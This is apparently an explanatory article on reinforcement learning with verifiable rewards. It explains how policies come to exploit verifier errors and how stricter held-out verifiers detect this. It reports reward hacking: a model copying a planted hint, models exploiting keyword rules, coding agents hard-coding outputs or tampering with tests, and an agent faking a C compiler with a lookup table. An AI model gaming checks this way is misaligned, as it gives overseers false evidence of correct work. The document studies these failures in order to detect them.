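# Held-out stricter verifiers as a check on overfitting to the training reward

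## What a held-out verifier is and why held-out tasks are not enough

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models with rewards from an automated check, called a verifier, that scores each response. A verifier may compare a final answer with a known solution, run a program against tests, pass a proof to a proof checker, or use another language model to judge the response. Verifiers make mistakes, and a model trained against one for long enough can learn to exploit them. As a safeguard, a held-out verifier, which is normally stricter, is used only to evaluate the result of training and never to supply rewards.

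### The training loop and the verifier's errors

Researchers call the model in training the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In each round, the policy receives a prompt, such as a request for a function that returns the median of a list, and samples several responses. The training verifier runs each response against its tests and returns a verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject, which serves as the reward. An update then changes the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward responses less probable. Under GRPO, a common update rule, the update depends on how each response's reward compares with the others in its group. If two of eight responses pass, the update strongly raises the probability of those two and more weakly lowers the probability of the other six. If all eight get the same verdict, the group has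 no effect.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) define the quantity that training maximises as the probability that the verifier accepts a response, averaged over prompts and sampled responses. An accepted response contributes the same amount whether it is correct or wrong.

If the tests for the median function contain only lists of odd length, a function that sorts the list and returns the middle element passes them all, even though it is wrong on a list of four numbers. This is a false acceptance, in which the verifier passes a response that fails the intended task. In a false rejection, the verifier fails a correct response, such as a function that returns 3.0 when the test compares the result with the text "3". *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-acceptance rate as the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-rejection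 rate as the share of correct responses that it rejects.

Neither error requires a bug in the ordinary sense. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes a verifiable reward as "exact with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent". The paper used a rule-based gate to decide which actions an AI agent may take in travel, banking and office tasks. Of 71 training runs that finished the task but broke a rule, 26 turned out to involve legitimate actions that the gate had wrongly refused. False rejections like these withhold reward from good work, but false acceptances lead more directly to a policy that scores well and does the task badly, because they reward bad work.

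### Three things one can hold back

The usual defence against overfitting in machine learning is to test the trained policy on held-out tasks, which here means programming problems it never saw, scored with the same kind of tests. This detects ordinary overfitting, where the policy has learned the specific training problems and does worse on others. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a case where this worked. The policy wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks proofs about the code, and the reward came from the Dafny checker. Before training, the average reward on held-out problems was 0.022. The policy quickly learned to earn more, but over about 13 passes through the data, its reward on the training problems pulled ahead of its reward on the held-out ones, which the authors interpreted as a sign of overfitting.

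One can also keep the same task and hold back some of its tests. For the median function, this means testing on lists of even length, where the function that returns the middle element fails. A stricter verifier, as meant here, rejects wrong responses that the training verifier accepts but requires nothing the task did not ask for. If the prompt never mentioned empty lists, a test that requires a particular result for an empty list makes the verifier harsher but not stricter in this sense.

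However, extra tests still run the same way as the original ones. A response that passes by ending the test process with a success code before any test has run will pass them too. Catching that requires a different judging procedure, such as calling the function from a separate process and comparing its outputs with those of a trusted implementation, or having a person read the code. Held-back tests and a different procedure both give the developer a held-out verifier, but new tasks alone do not, because the training verifier still grades them.

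New tasks scored by the training verifier do not reveal verifier overfitting, where gains in score come from the verifier's errors and not from doing the task better. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the training reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended task. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on the training examples and badly on new ones under the same metric. An over-optimised model improves on new examples too, but under a metric that measures the task wrongly.

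Some verifier errors affect only one task. A misprinted entry in an answer key rewards one wrong answer to one question, and a policy that learns that answer gains nothing on other tasks, so new tasks would expose the error. But a gap in the way the verifier judges is present on every task it judges, including held-out ones. These shared errors are also more worrying because all prompts train the same parameters. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) found that a wrong answer ended up more common in a small multiplication model when it was accepted on more prompts.

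### An example with 1,000 responses

Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 tasks once before training and once afterwards. For simplicity, assume the verifier never rejects a correct response.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 400 | 420 |
| Wrong but accepted | 50 | 300 |
| Rejected | 550 | 280 |
| Score under the training verifier | 45% | 72% |
| Score under a perfect check | 40% | 42% |
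| Verifier gap | 5 points | 30 points |

The score under the training verifier rises by 27 points, but only 2 of those points are real improvement. The other 25 come from growth in the verifier gap, which is the score under the training verifier minus the score under the held-out one on the same responses. This gap grows from 5 points to 30.

The verifier is the same in both columns, but its false-acceptance rate rose from 8% (50 of 600 wrong responses) before training to 52% (300 of 580) after. Training changed the policy's wrong responses, and more of them are now the kind the verifier accepts. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate afterwards.

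Suppose the trained policy is then tested on 1,000 tasks it has never seen. If the same kinds of mistakes pass on these tasks, the pass rate on the training verifier will again be about 72%. The difference between old and new tasks will be close to zero, and a developer who looks only at that difference will conclude that the policy generalises well. This is true in the sense that the policy has learned a method of passing the verifier that also works on new tasks.

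Moya and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case with a real but very small language model. Each task gave the model six digits and a table of replacements, and asked for the resulting string of twelve digits. A response was correct only if all twelve digits were right, but the training verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose first ten were wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, they tested the policy on combinations of table and input that it had not trained on. The training verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five repetitions with different random seeds. Testing on held-out tasks with only the training verifier would have made this run look like a near-perfect success.

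The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers planted the hint and, before reinforcement learning began, trained the half-billion-parameter model on demonstrations that copied it. The replacement tables also recurred across the training and test sets, so the test tasks were only somewhat new.

Their theoretical argument is much broader. It starts from two hypothetical worlds with the same prompts, starting policy and verifier. Every response the verifier accepts is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. Training doesn't use correctness, so the complete record of prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients has the same distribution in both worlds, and a monitor that uses only this record will raise an alarm equally often in both. Scoring held-out tasks with the training verifier only adds more verdicts from the same source, so the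 argument still applies. The result assumes that the monitor has no other information about correctness. A developer who knows the task and reads fifty accepted responses may well spot the problem immediately, but would then be acting as a second verifier.

The remedy is to score the same responses twice, first with the training verifier and then with verifiers that the policy never trained against. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, proposes doing this at every checkpoint and reporting the fraction of behaviour passed by the training verifier that a panel of held-out verifiers rejects. With a perfect panel, that fraction in the table above would rise from 50 in 450 (11%) to 300 in 720 (42%). Wan and colleagues found no such measurements in robotics, but some exist for language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement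 Learning* (2026), for example, a reference panel rejected a growing share of what the training verifier had newly credited.

Held-out tasks are still necessary, because a memorised correct solution passes even the strictest verifier on the task it came from. It is best to apply both verifiers to responses on new tasks. If scores from the same verifier are lower on new tasks than on old ones, this suggests ordinary overfitting. A growing gap between the two verifiers' scores when both score the same responses suggests verifier overfitting.

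### Where the idea comes from

The design is older than RLVR. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. Practitioners knew that optimising too hard against such a model made responses worse, but measuring the effect required many expensive human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised the policy against a proxy alone and used the gold model only to score the result.

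They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite, with no change to the policy's parameters. The other way was reinforcement learning proper. To put both on one scale they measured how far the resulting distribution of responses had moved from the starting policy's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. For best-of-n it has a closed form, log n − (n − 1)/n, so that n = 1,000 gives about 6 units and n = 60,000 about 10. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy's score set to zero, the gold score R followed these curves:

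- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method and each proxy. a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly optimisation erodes it. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance. (The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and the authors say it probably fails close to the start.) The proxy's own score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so it gives no sign that the gold score has peaked.

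There is good evidence for the best-of-n curve, because Gao and colleagues chose its form when they had data only up to n = 1,000 and then tested its prediction up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores began to fall later. Gold scores for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same difference between proxy and gold scores. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score available at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depends on their settings.

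The curves average over many questions, and single questions do not follow them neatly. In one sample, the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which the proxy scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored fairly high.

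Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to optimisation moving the policy towards responses unlike those the proxy learned from, where the proxy's scores no longer track quality. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not explain the decline, because selecting on the gold score plus such noise would still raise the gold score. If the noise and the gold score had equal variances, half of each apparent gain would be real.

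*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and examined how much gain the preference data allows. They concluded that the attainable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Squaring the number of comparisons therefore raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%.

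Unlike any practical check, the gold model is right by definition within the experiment, because it generated the labels. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. A few months earlier, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had tried a design that needs no gold standard. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a preference model (their term for a reward model) on each half. They used the "train" model as the reward and scored the policy with the "test" model. The two models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the train model scored the policy higher. Smaller preference models were easier to exploit than larger ones.

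Bai and colleagues called these experiments inconclusive because both preference models might fail in the same way. This worry is serious because the test model was the same kind of model as the train model, no stricter, and was trained on other comparisons from the same collection. Such a pair can reveal errors that one model picked up from its half of the data. But if the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer confident answers, both models will have learned to score them higher, and their scores will rise together.

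RLVR replaced the learned reward model with a program for tasks such as mathematics and code, so the question of how hard one can optimize against a reward model became one of which wrong answers the program accepts. The program is also a proxy. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), both rule-based answer checkers and small verifier models make systematic errors, accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some correct ones. The perfect check in the table above is rarely available. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that studies of hacking rely on held-out suites, probes and anecdote because the true reward of an individual response is unavailable. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* therefore treats its own strict verifier as a working proxy for correctness, not a proof of it. Any wrong response that both verifiers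 accept counts as correct in both scores, so the gap between them misses it. If a held-out verifier rejected only 100 of the 300 wrong responses that passed after training, it would report 62%, and the gap would be 10 points instead of the true 30.

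## How a policy comes to exploit its verifier's errors

A policy can come to exploit its verifier without searching for loopholes. If it occasionally produces a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, training can reinforce that answer. The simplest case has one prompt and three kinds of response: correct, with probability c; wrong but accepted by the verifier, with probability a; and rejected, with probability r. This assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response.

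### The best policy under a KL penalty

RLVR typically maximises the reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy for this objective gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Since the reward is 1 or 0, every accepted response gets the same factor, e^(1/β), and every rejected response gets a factor of 1.

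Suppose c, a and r start at 0.02, 0.10 and 0.88, and the factor is 10 (β is about 0.43). Multiplying c and a by 10 gives 0.20 and 1.00, while r stays at 0.88. Dividing all three by their total, 2.08, gives about 0.096, 0.481 and 0.423. The pass rate rises from 12% to 58% and correctness from 2% to 9.6%, so wrong answers account for 38 of the 46 points gained in the pass rate. The share of passes that are wrong stays at five in six, because multiplying c and a by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. Weakening the penalty raises the pass rate towards 100%, but correctness can never exceed one in six.

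### Why the more common response pulls ahead

Some recipes leave the penalty out, and then even that ratio is not safe. Let the policy have exactly one response of each kind, and give each response an adjustable number θ, called a logit. The softmax rule turns logits into probabilities by dividing each e^θ by the sum of all three. Training follows the gradient of the pass rate, c + a. For a response with probability p and reward R, the gradient with respect to its logit is p(R − c − a). Since 1 − c − a = r, the logits change at these rates:

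- correct: cr
- wrong but accepted: ar
- rejected: −r(1 − r)

The logarithm of c/a is the difference between the first two logits, so it changes at rate (c − a)r. Both accepted responses earn the same reward, but the policy produces one more often, so training reinforces that one more often. As a result, the response that starts out more likely becomes even more likely relative to the other.

Correctness can still rise for a while. The logarithm of c changes at the rate of the correct response's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the rates of all three logits. This difference equals r[c − c² − a² + r(1 − r)], so correctness falls when c is less than c² + a² − r(1 − r). At the starting values above, the right-hand side is about −0.095, so correctness rises at first, as both accepted responses take probability from the rejected one. Later, when the rejected response has little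 probability left, the accepted wrong response takes probability from the correct one.

The last column below shows the solution to these equations from the same starting point. The middle column shows the best policy under a KL penalty weak enough to reach the same pass rate.

| Pass rate | Correct, best policy under a KL penalty | Correct, gradient ascent without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (start) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
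| 58% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 15.0% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 16.5% | 0.9% |

Under gradient ascent, the share of correct responses peaks at about 4% and falls back to its starting level by the time the pass rate reaches 95%. If c and a swap their starting values, the same equations give about 98% correct responses at a pass rate of 99%. A verifier that accepts some wrong responses can therefore train a good policy or a useless one, depending on what the policy tended to do before training.

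The derivation assumes exact gradients, tiny steps, a fixed verifier and a single prompt, and it ignores GRPO's rescaling within groups. Sampling further disadvantages rare correct answers. With the starting values above, a group of eight responses has a 57% chance of containing an accepted wrong answer and only a 15% chance of containing a correct one. If a correct answer can be written in many ways, each with its own logit, the responses compete individually, and one stock wrong answer can beat a hundred rarer correct ones. Moya and colleagues, who use the same three-response example, caution that the effect comes from the softmax parameterisation and that other policies may not show it.

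### What changes when prompts share parameters

A language model has no separate logit for each response, and rewarding a shortcut on one prompt makes it more likely on others. Moya and colleagues worked out when the wrong share of accepted responses grows in this general setting. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probability of correct, accepted wrong and rejected responses, and let q be the wrong share of accepted responses. Under exact gradient ascent, q grows precisely when

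(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and for fixed gradients it grows with q, so it favours a shortcut more strongly when the shortcut is already common. The first term measures whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong responses over correct ones. In the three-response example, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so the wrong share grows only if it starts above one half. With shared parameters, the first term can be positive, and then the wrong share grows however small it is. For example, in the median task from the previous section, learning to sort the list and return an element makes both the correct function and the one that works only for odd lengths more likely, and it may favour the latter, shorter function more.

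Correctness does not necessarily fall when a growing share of accepted outputs is wrong, because the pass rate is rising too. Correctness equals p(1 − q), where p is the pass rate and q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. It falls while the loss from the growing wrong share, p times the rate of change of q, exceeds the gain from the rising pass rate, (1 − q) times the rate of change of p. Moya and colleagues prove that training raises reward while lowering correctness over some stretch if and only if this happens at some moment.

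They first tested the analysis on contextual bandits, one-step problems in which a policy sees a situation and picks a response. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The three-response model would have predicted recovery at 30%, because most accepted responses were correct at the start. The shared features therefore made the outcome worse.

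Their language-model experiment, in which acceptance reached 99.4% and correctness fell to 2.2%, is consistent with this. Before reinforcement learning, about 39% of responses were wrong but accepted, compared with 30.5% that were correct. Starting from those averages, the three-response equations predict that about 28% of responses would still be correct at 99.4% acceptance. Shared parameters are a likely reason the actual figure was so much lower, since copying the hint is a single habit that works on every prompt, while a correct answer needs twelve separate replacements.

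### What the verifier's own record leaves open

The previous section's argument from two hypothetical worlds also applies when the developer already knows that some accepted responses are wrong. Swapping which accepted responses are correct and which are wrong in one world produces a second world with the same training record. Any guess about whether a particular accepted response is correct is therefore right in one world and wrong in the other, so no monitor is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss on that response.

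A training method that uses only this record can't guarantee a fix either. It makes the same updates in both worlds, so an update that lowers the probability of accepted wrong responses in one lowers the probability of correct responses in the other. This is also true with a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Moya and colleagues show that the probability of accepted wrong responses can differ from its starting value by at most √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy. For this bound to guarantee a change of no more than 5 percentage points, K would have to stay below 0.005, whereas the KL optimum in the example above has a K of about 0.6. A penalty may still help on a particular task, even without a guarantee.

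Moya and colleagues added labels from outside the verifier by auditing accepted responses to check whether they were correct. They used these audits to lower the probability of responses found to be wrong, while leaving the growth in acceptance roughly unchanged. In the digit-replacement task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Their audit labels were always right, but human reviewers would sometimes make mistakes.

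### Random errors and persistent errors

So far, this section has assumed that a wrong response the verifier accepts is rewarded every time. Many analyses of noisy verifiers make the milder assumption that errors are random. With a false-acceptance rate of 10%, random errors give every wrong answer a one-in-ten chance of a reward on each attempt, so a correct answer earns ten times as much on average. If the errors are persistent, the verifier rewards the same tenth of wrong answers every time, exactly as much as correct ones, and never rewards the rest. Testing the verifier on a fixed set of responses would give the same 10% rate in both cases.

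With random errors, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds the average for a wrong one by J = 1 − (false-acceptance rate) − (false-rejection rate). As long as J is positive, training still pushes towards correct answers, but more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems while flipping verdicts independently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports the results. Without flipped verdicts, the model solved 20.8% of problems at the first attempt. With J at 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances. At J = 0 it learned nothing, and below 0 it collapsed.

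Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied tolerance to random errors more closely. They trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. Each time a prompt came up, with probability p, they inverted every test result for all 16 responses. They scored the trained model on 90 other problems with uncorrupted tests. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage, the quantity that sets how strongly GRPO reinforces or discourages each response. On average, the advantages shrink to (1 − 2p) times their clean values, so 20% noise leaves 60% of the signal.

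Averaged over two late checkpoints, the clean runs scored 0.890. Runs with up to 20% noise came within 1 point of that, and runs with 30% noise within about 2. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval spans a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so that much noise may still be harmful. Peak scores fell by 8 points at 40% noise and by 30 points at 50%. The way errors clustered also mattered. At 10% noise, inverting whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, while inverting single responses gave 0.864 and inverting single test results gave 0.854, though the last two figures come from only two runs each.

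The paper's title suggests a broader conclusion than its experiments support. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled noise does not model persistent blind spots. They came closer to real errors when they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's test score on validation problems peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores for the policy's responses kept rising. They ran each judge only once, and it scored training problems rather than validation problems, so they say only that this pattern is consistent with over-optimisation.

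In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and persistent errors directly. They used arithmetic with long decimals, which is easy to check exactly, and introduced one kind of error at a time into the check. The table gives the percentage of 500 new questions that each model answered correctly at the first attempt.

| Training verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
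|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact check | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. The persistent errors lowered it far more, and the "python" rule left both models much worse than before training, although few responses contained the word at first. The two keywords had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. Models trained with the "Certainly" rule opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Once every response passed, the reward no longer favoured correct answers, so accuracy stalled.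 Models trained with the "python" rule wrote Python-like code and made up its output.

To predict whether a model would learn to exploit a trigger or drop it, Egashira and colleagues defined the trigger's conditional advantage as how much better or worse, on average, a response containing it scores under the exact check than the other responses to the same question. They then trained a separate model for each of several dozen three-word phrases. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses at the start and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model rewarded for it came to repeat the prompt endlessly and ended at 2% accuracy. The phrase "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses at the start. The model rewarded for that phrase dropped it and reached 89% accuracy. This fits the three-response picture, in which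 an accepted wrong response must be common enough at the start to compete with the correct one. In another run, the trigger was "python", which the model never wrote, and it trained as if the verifier had no flaw.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much its errors would harm training. Egashira and colleagues halved the band of accepted near-misses, leaving only answers on one side of the true value. The verifier then accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the trained models did worse. A one-sided band pushes the policy towards consistently overestimating or consistently underestimating.

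The effect of a verifier error depends on how consistently it occurs. When the "python" rule fired only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting the rule and did almost as well as with the exact check. One would expect this from the rewards. A wrong answer that receives an average reward of 0.8 does better than a rejected one, so it can spread early on, but correct answers outcompete it once they become common. One run of the Qwen model at 80% followed this course, with performance falling at first and recovering after about 100 steps.

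Persistent false rejections did less harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a delay.

Egashira and colleagues chose simple errors and a simple task so that they could count every mistake, and they found the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model. Natural errors are more complicated, and Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. They add that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. In one study, random rewards raised the score of a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points, compared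 with 29.1 points for true rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, but the result makes an improvement in a Qwen model weak evidence that its verifier was good.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If the verifier's errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can adjust the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes two ways to do this. Here, f is the false-acceptance rate and g is the false-rejection rate, with f + g below 1.

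The backward correction replaces each verdict v, which is 1 or 0, with (v − f)/(1 − f − g). With f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, an accepted response counts for about 1.29 and a rejected one for about −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, so the corrected reward averages exactly 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. When errors are frequent, the denominator is small, and dividing by it magnifies random fluctuations in the reward.

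The forward correction needs only g. It weights accepted responses by g and rejected ones by g − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0 for a correct response and −0.7 for a wrong one, so the average update only makes wrong responses less likely, and it points in the same direction as training on true rewards. The paper estimated g by having a small language model re-examine a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Across four models and six mathematics benchmarks, the correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over training on the checker's uncorrected rewards.

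Both corrections also worked when the errors were less regular. The false-rejection rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and a fixed scrambling function of the question and response determined each verdict. Training without correction lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The same response to the same question would always have received the same verdict, but a small change in wording could change it, so the policy had no general habit to learn.

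In principle, neither correction helps against an error that the policy can learn, because both depend only on the verdict. A correct response and a wrong one that the verifier consistently accepts both get a verdict of 1 and therefore the same corrected reward, so the policy still moves towards whichever is more common. Both corrections only shift or rescale the verdict. With an exact gradient, a shift has no effect and a rescaling changes only the speed of learning, so Egashira and colleagues describe the method as effectively a change in learning rate. Its measured gains presumably come from sampled updates, from the balance between reward and KL penalty, or from replacing GRPO's usual normalisation, which would otherwise cancel the correction.

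The assumption of a constant rate also fails, since the false-acceptance rate can rise during training. Under some of the planted errors it approached 100%, so f + g was no longer safely below 1. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even when it used the true error rates, if the answer key contained wrong answers that the model tended to give. They found no test of either correction against false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger.

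Egashira and colleagues used the exact check as the reward on some training steps to supply the missing information. Using it on one step in ten was enough for most of the stalled runs to recover, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Once the exact check supplies rewards, it can no longer serve as the held-out verifier.

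## Choosing a stricter check for code, mathematics and proofs

Few tasks have a check as exact as comparing two long decimals. For code, mathematics and formal proofs, a developer usually has to choose among imperfect checks. A good check tests outputs against the same specification as the training verifier, adds no requirements, makes different errors and is practical to run.

### What to look for

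The specification consists of the requirements in the prompt and in any document it refers to. If the held-out verifier enforces anything else, correct responses will fail it, and the gap will grow for reasons unrelated to the policy. A common example in code is a test that imports a helper function under a name that isn't in the prompt. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) classes this kind of test as too narrow.

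A reference solution that passes both verifiers shows that one response can satisfy both. It doesn't show that the prompt states every requirement the tests check, because whoever wrote the solution may have already known those requirements. A better check is to give a second programmer only the prompt and see whether their solution passes.

It matters more that the held-out verifier makes different errors from the training verifier than that it makes few, because the gap between their scores misses any wrong response that both accept. A held-out verifier that accepts only 5% of wrong responses in a general sample will catch nothing if the policy has learned to produce the kind it accepts. One that accepts 20%, for reasons unrelated to the training verifier's errors, would still reject about 80% of this policy's wrong responses.

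A held-out verifier can use far more compute per response than a training verifier because it runs far less often. A training run of 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, needs 256,000 verdicts. Evaluating 500 responses at each of 10 checkpoints needs 5,000. A held-out verifier that uses 50 times as much compute per response would use about as much in total as the training verifier. The developer can reduce this further by running it mainly on responses that the training verifier accepted, since these include every false acceptance. They can add a small sample of rejected responses to look for false rejections.

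The main ways of being stricter catch different mistakes:

| Stricter check | A wrong response it can catch | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| More inputs | A median function that fails on lists of even length | An error on a kind of input that nobody included |
| Combinations of features | A database that can join tables and group rows, but not in the same query | An error in a combination that nobody tried |
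| Invariance under rewording | A list of the examples, offered as a general rule | A wrong rule that doesn't depend on the wording |
| Checking the derivation | The right number, reached by an invalid argument | A flaw that the grader overlooks |
| Independent proof checker | A proof that relies on an extra axiom | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Human review | A patch that fixes one thing and breaks another | A fault that is hard to see by reading |

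### Withholding tests at random

For code, the obvious stricter check is to run more tests, as MBPP+ does for a standard set of short Python problems. If nobody has written extra tests, the easiest substitute is to leave some of the existing ones out of the training reward.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how well withheld tests catch bad solutions. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10. An AI coding agent then had ten minutes to write a solution. It could read and edit the remaining tests and the script that ran them, which were in its directory, but it did not know about the withheld tests. The experiment involved no training, so it shows which bad solutions withheld tests catch but not how often reinforcement learning produces them.

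The researchers used "reward hacking" only for agents that hard-coded the expected outputs or tampered with the tests. They classified heuristic solutions separately, such as a program that solved small inputs by brute force and returned a fixed answer for large ones because that answer was usually right.

On the 145 problems whose tests were unambiguous, no hard-coded solution passed the withheld tests, but some heuristics did. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, submitted a heuristic on 20.7% of these problems. Most of these heuristics failed the visible tests, but six passed them all, and three of those six also passed the withheld tests.

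Random withholding has this weakness because the withheld tests come from the same collection as the visible ones. A heuristic that fails on 5% of the inputs in that collection has a 60% chance of passing ten tests drawn at random, and one that fails only on a kind of input missing from the collection will always pass. Gabor and colleagues blame a poor spread of test cases for the three that got through.

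Four honest attempts passed the visible tests but failed a withheld one, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an edge case. The researchers counted these failures as false positives because they wanted to detect hacking. For a developer who wants to know whether the program does the task, the rejections are correct, provided that the task set a time limit.

A language model that read the problem and the final code detected hacks better than the withheld tests did. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors as judges, and GPT-5 made one, flagging a legitimate solution as a heuristic. But the data contained only 12 true hacks. People reviewed the submissions that at least one method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that every method missed would probably not appear in the counts. Contest solutions are also short, and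 Gabor and colleagues point out that in another benchmark, model judges were much less reliable on large code repositories.

### Withholding combinations of features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent visible tests that each exercise one feature, and withholds tests that combine features. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For a database, the visible tests try joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a withheld test may need all three in one query. The agent also gets a written specification for each task, which says that users will combine features. A reference program for each task passes both sets of tests.

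In one run, an agent wrote a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the withheld ones. It had written a separate handler for each feature, and the handlers shared no information, so the code for grouping rows could not find columns that a join had introduced. Randomly withheld single-feature tests would probably have missed this flaw, because each feature worked on its own.

Another agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the withheld ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests,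 so it kept the table, although almost any withheld test would have shown that the table didn't work as a compiler.

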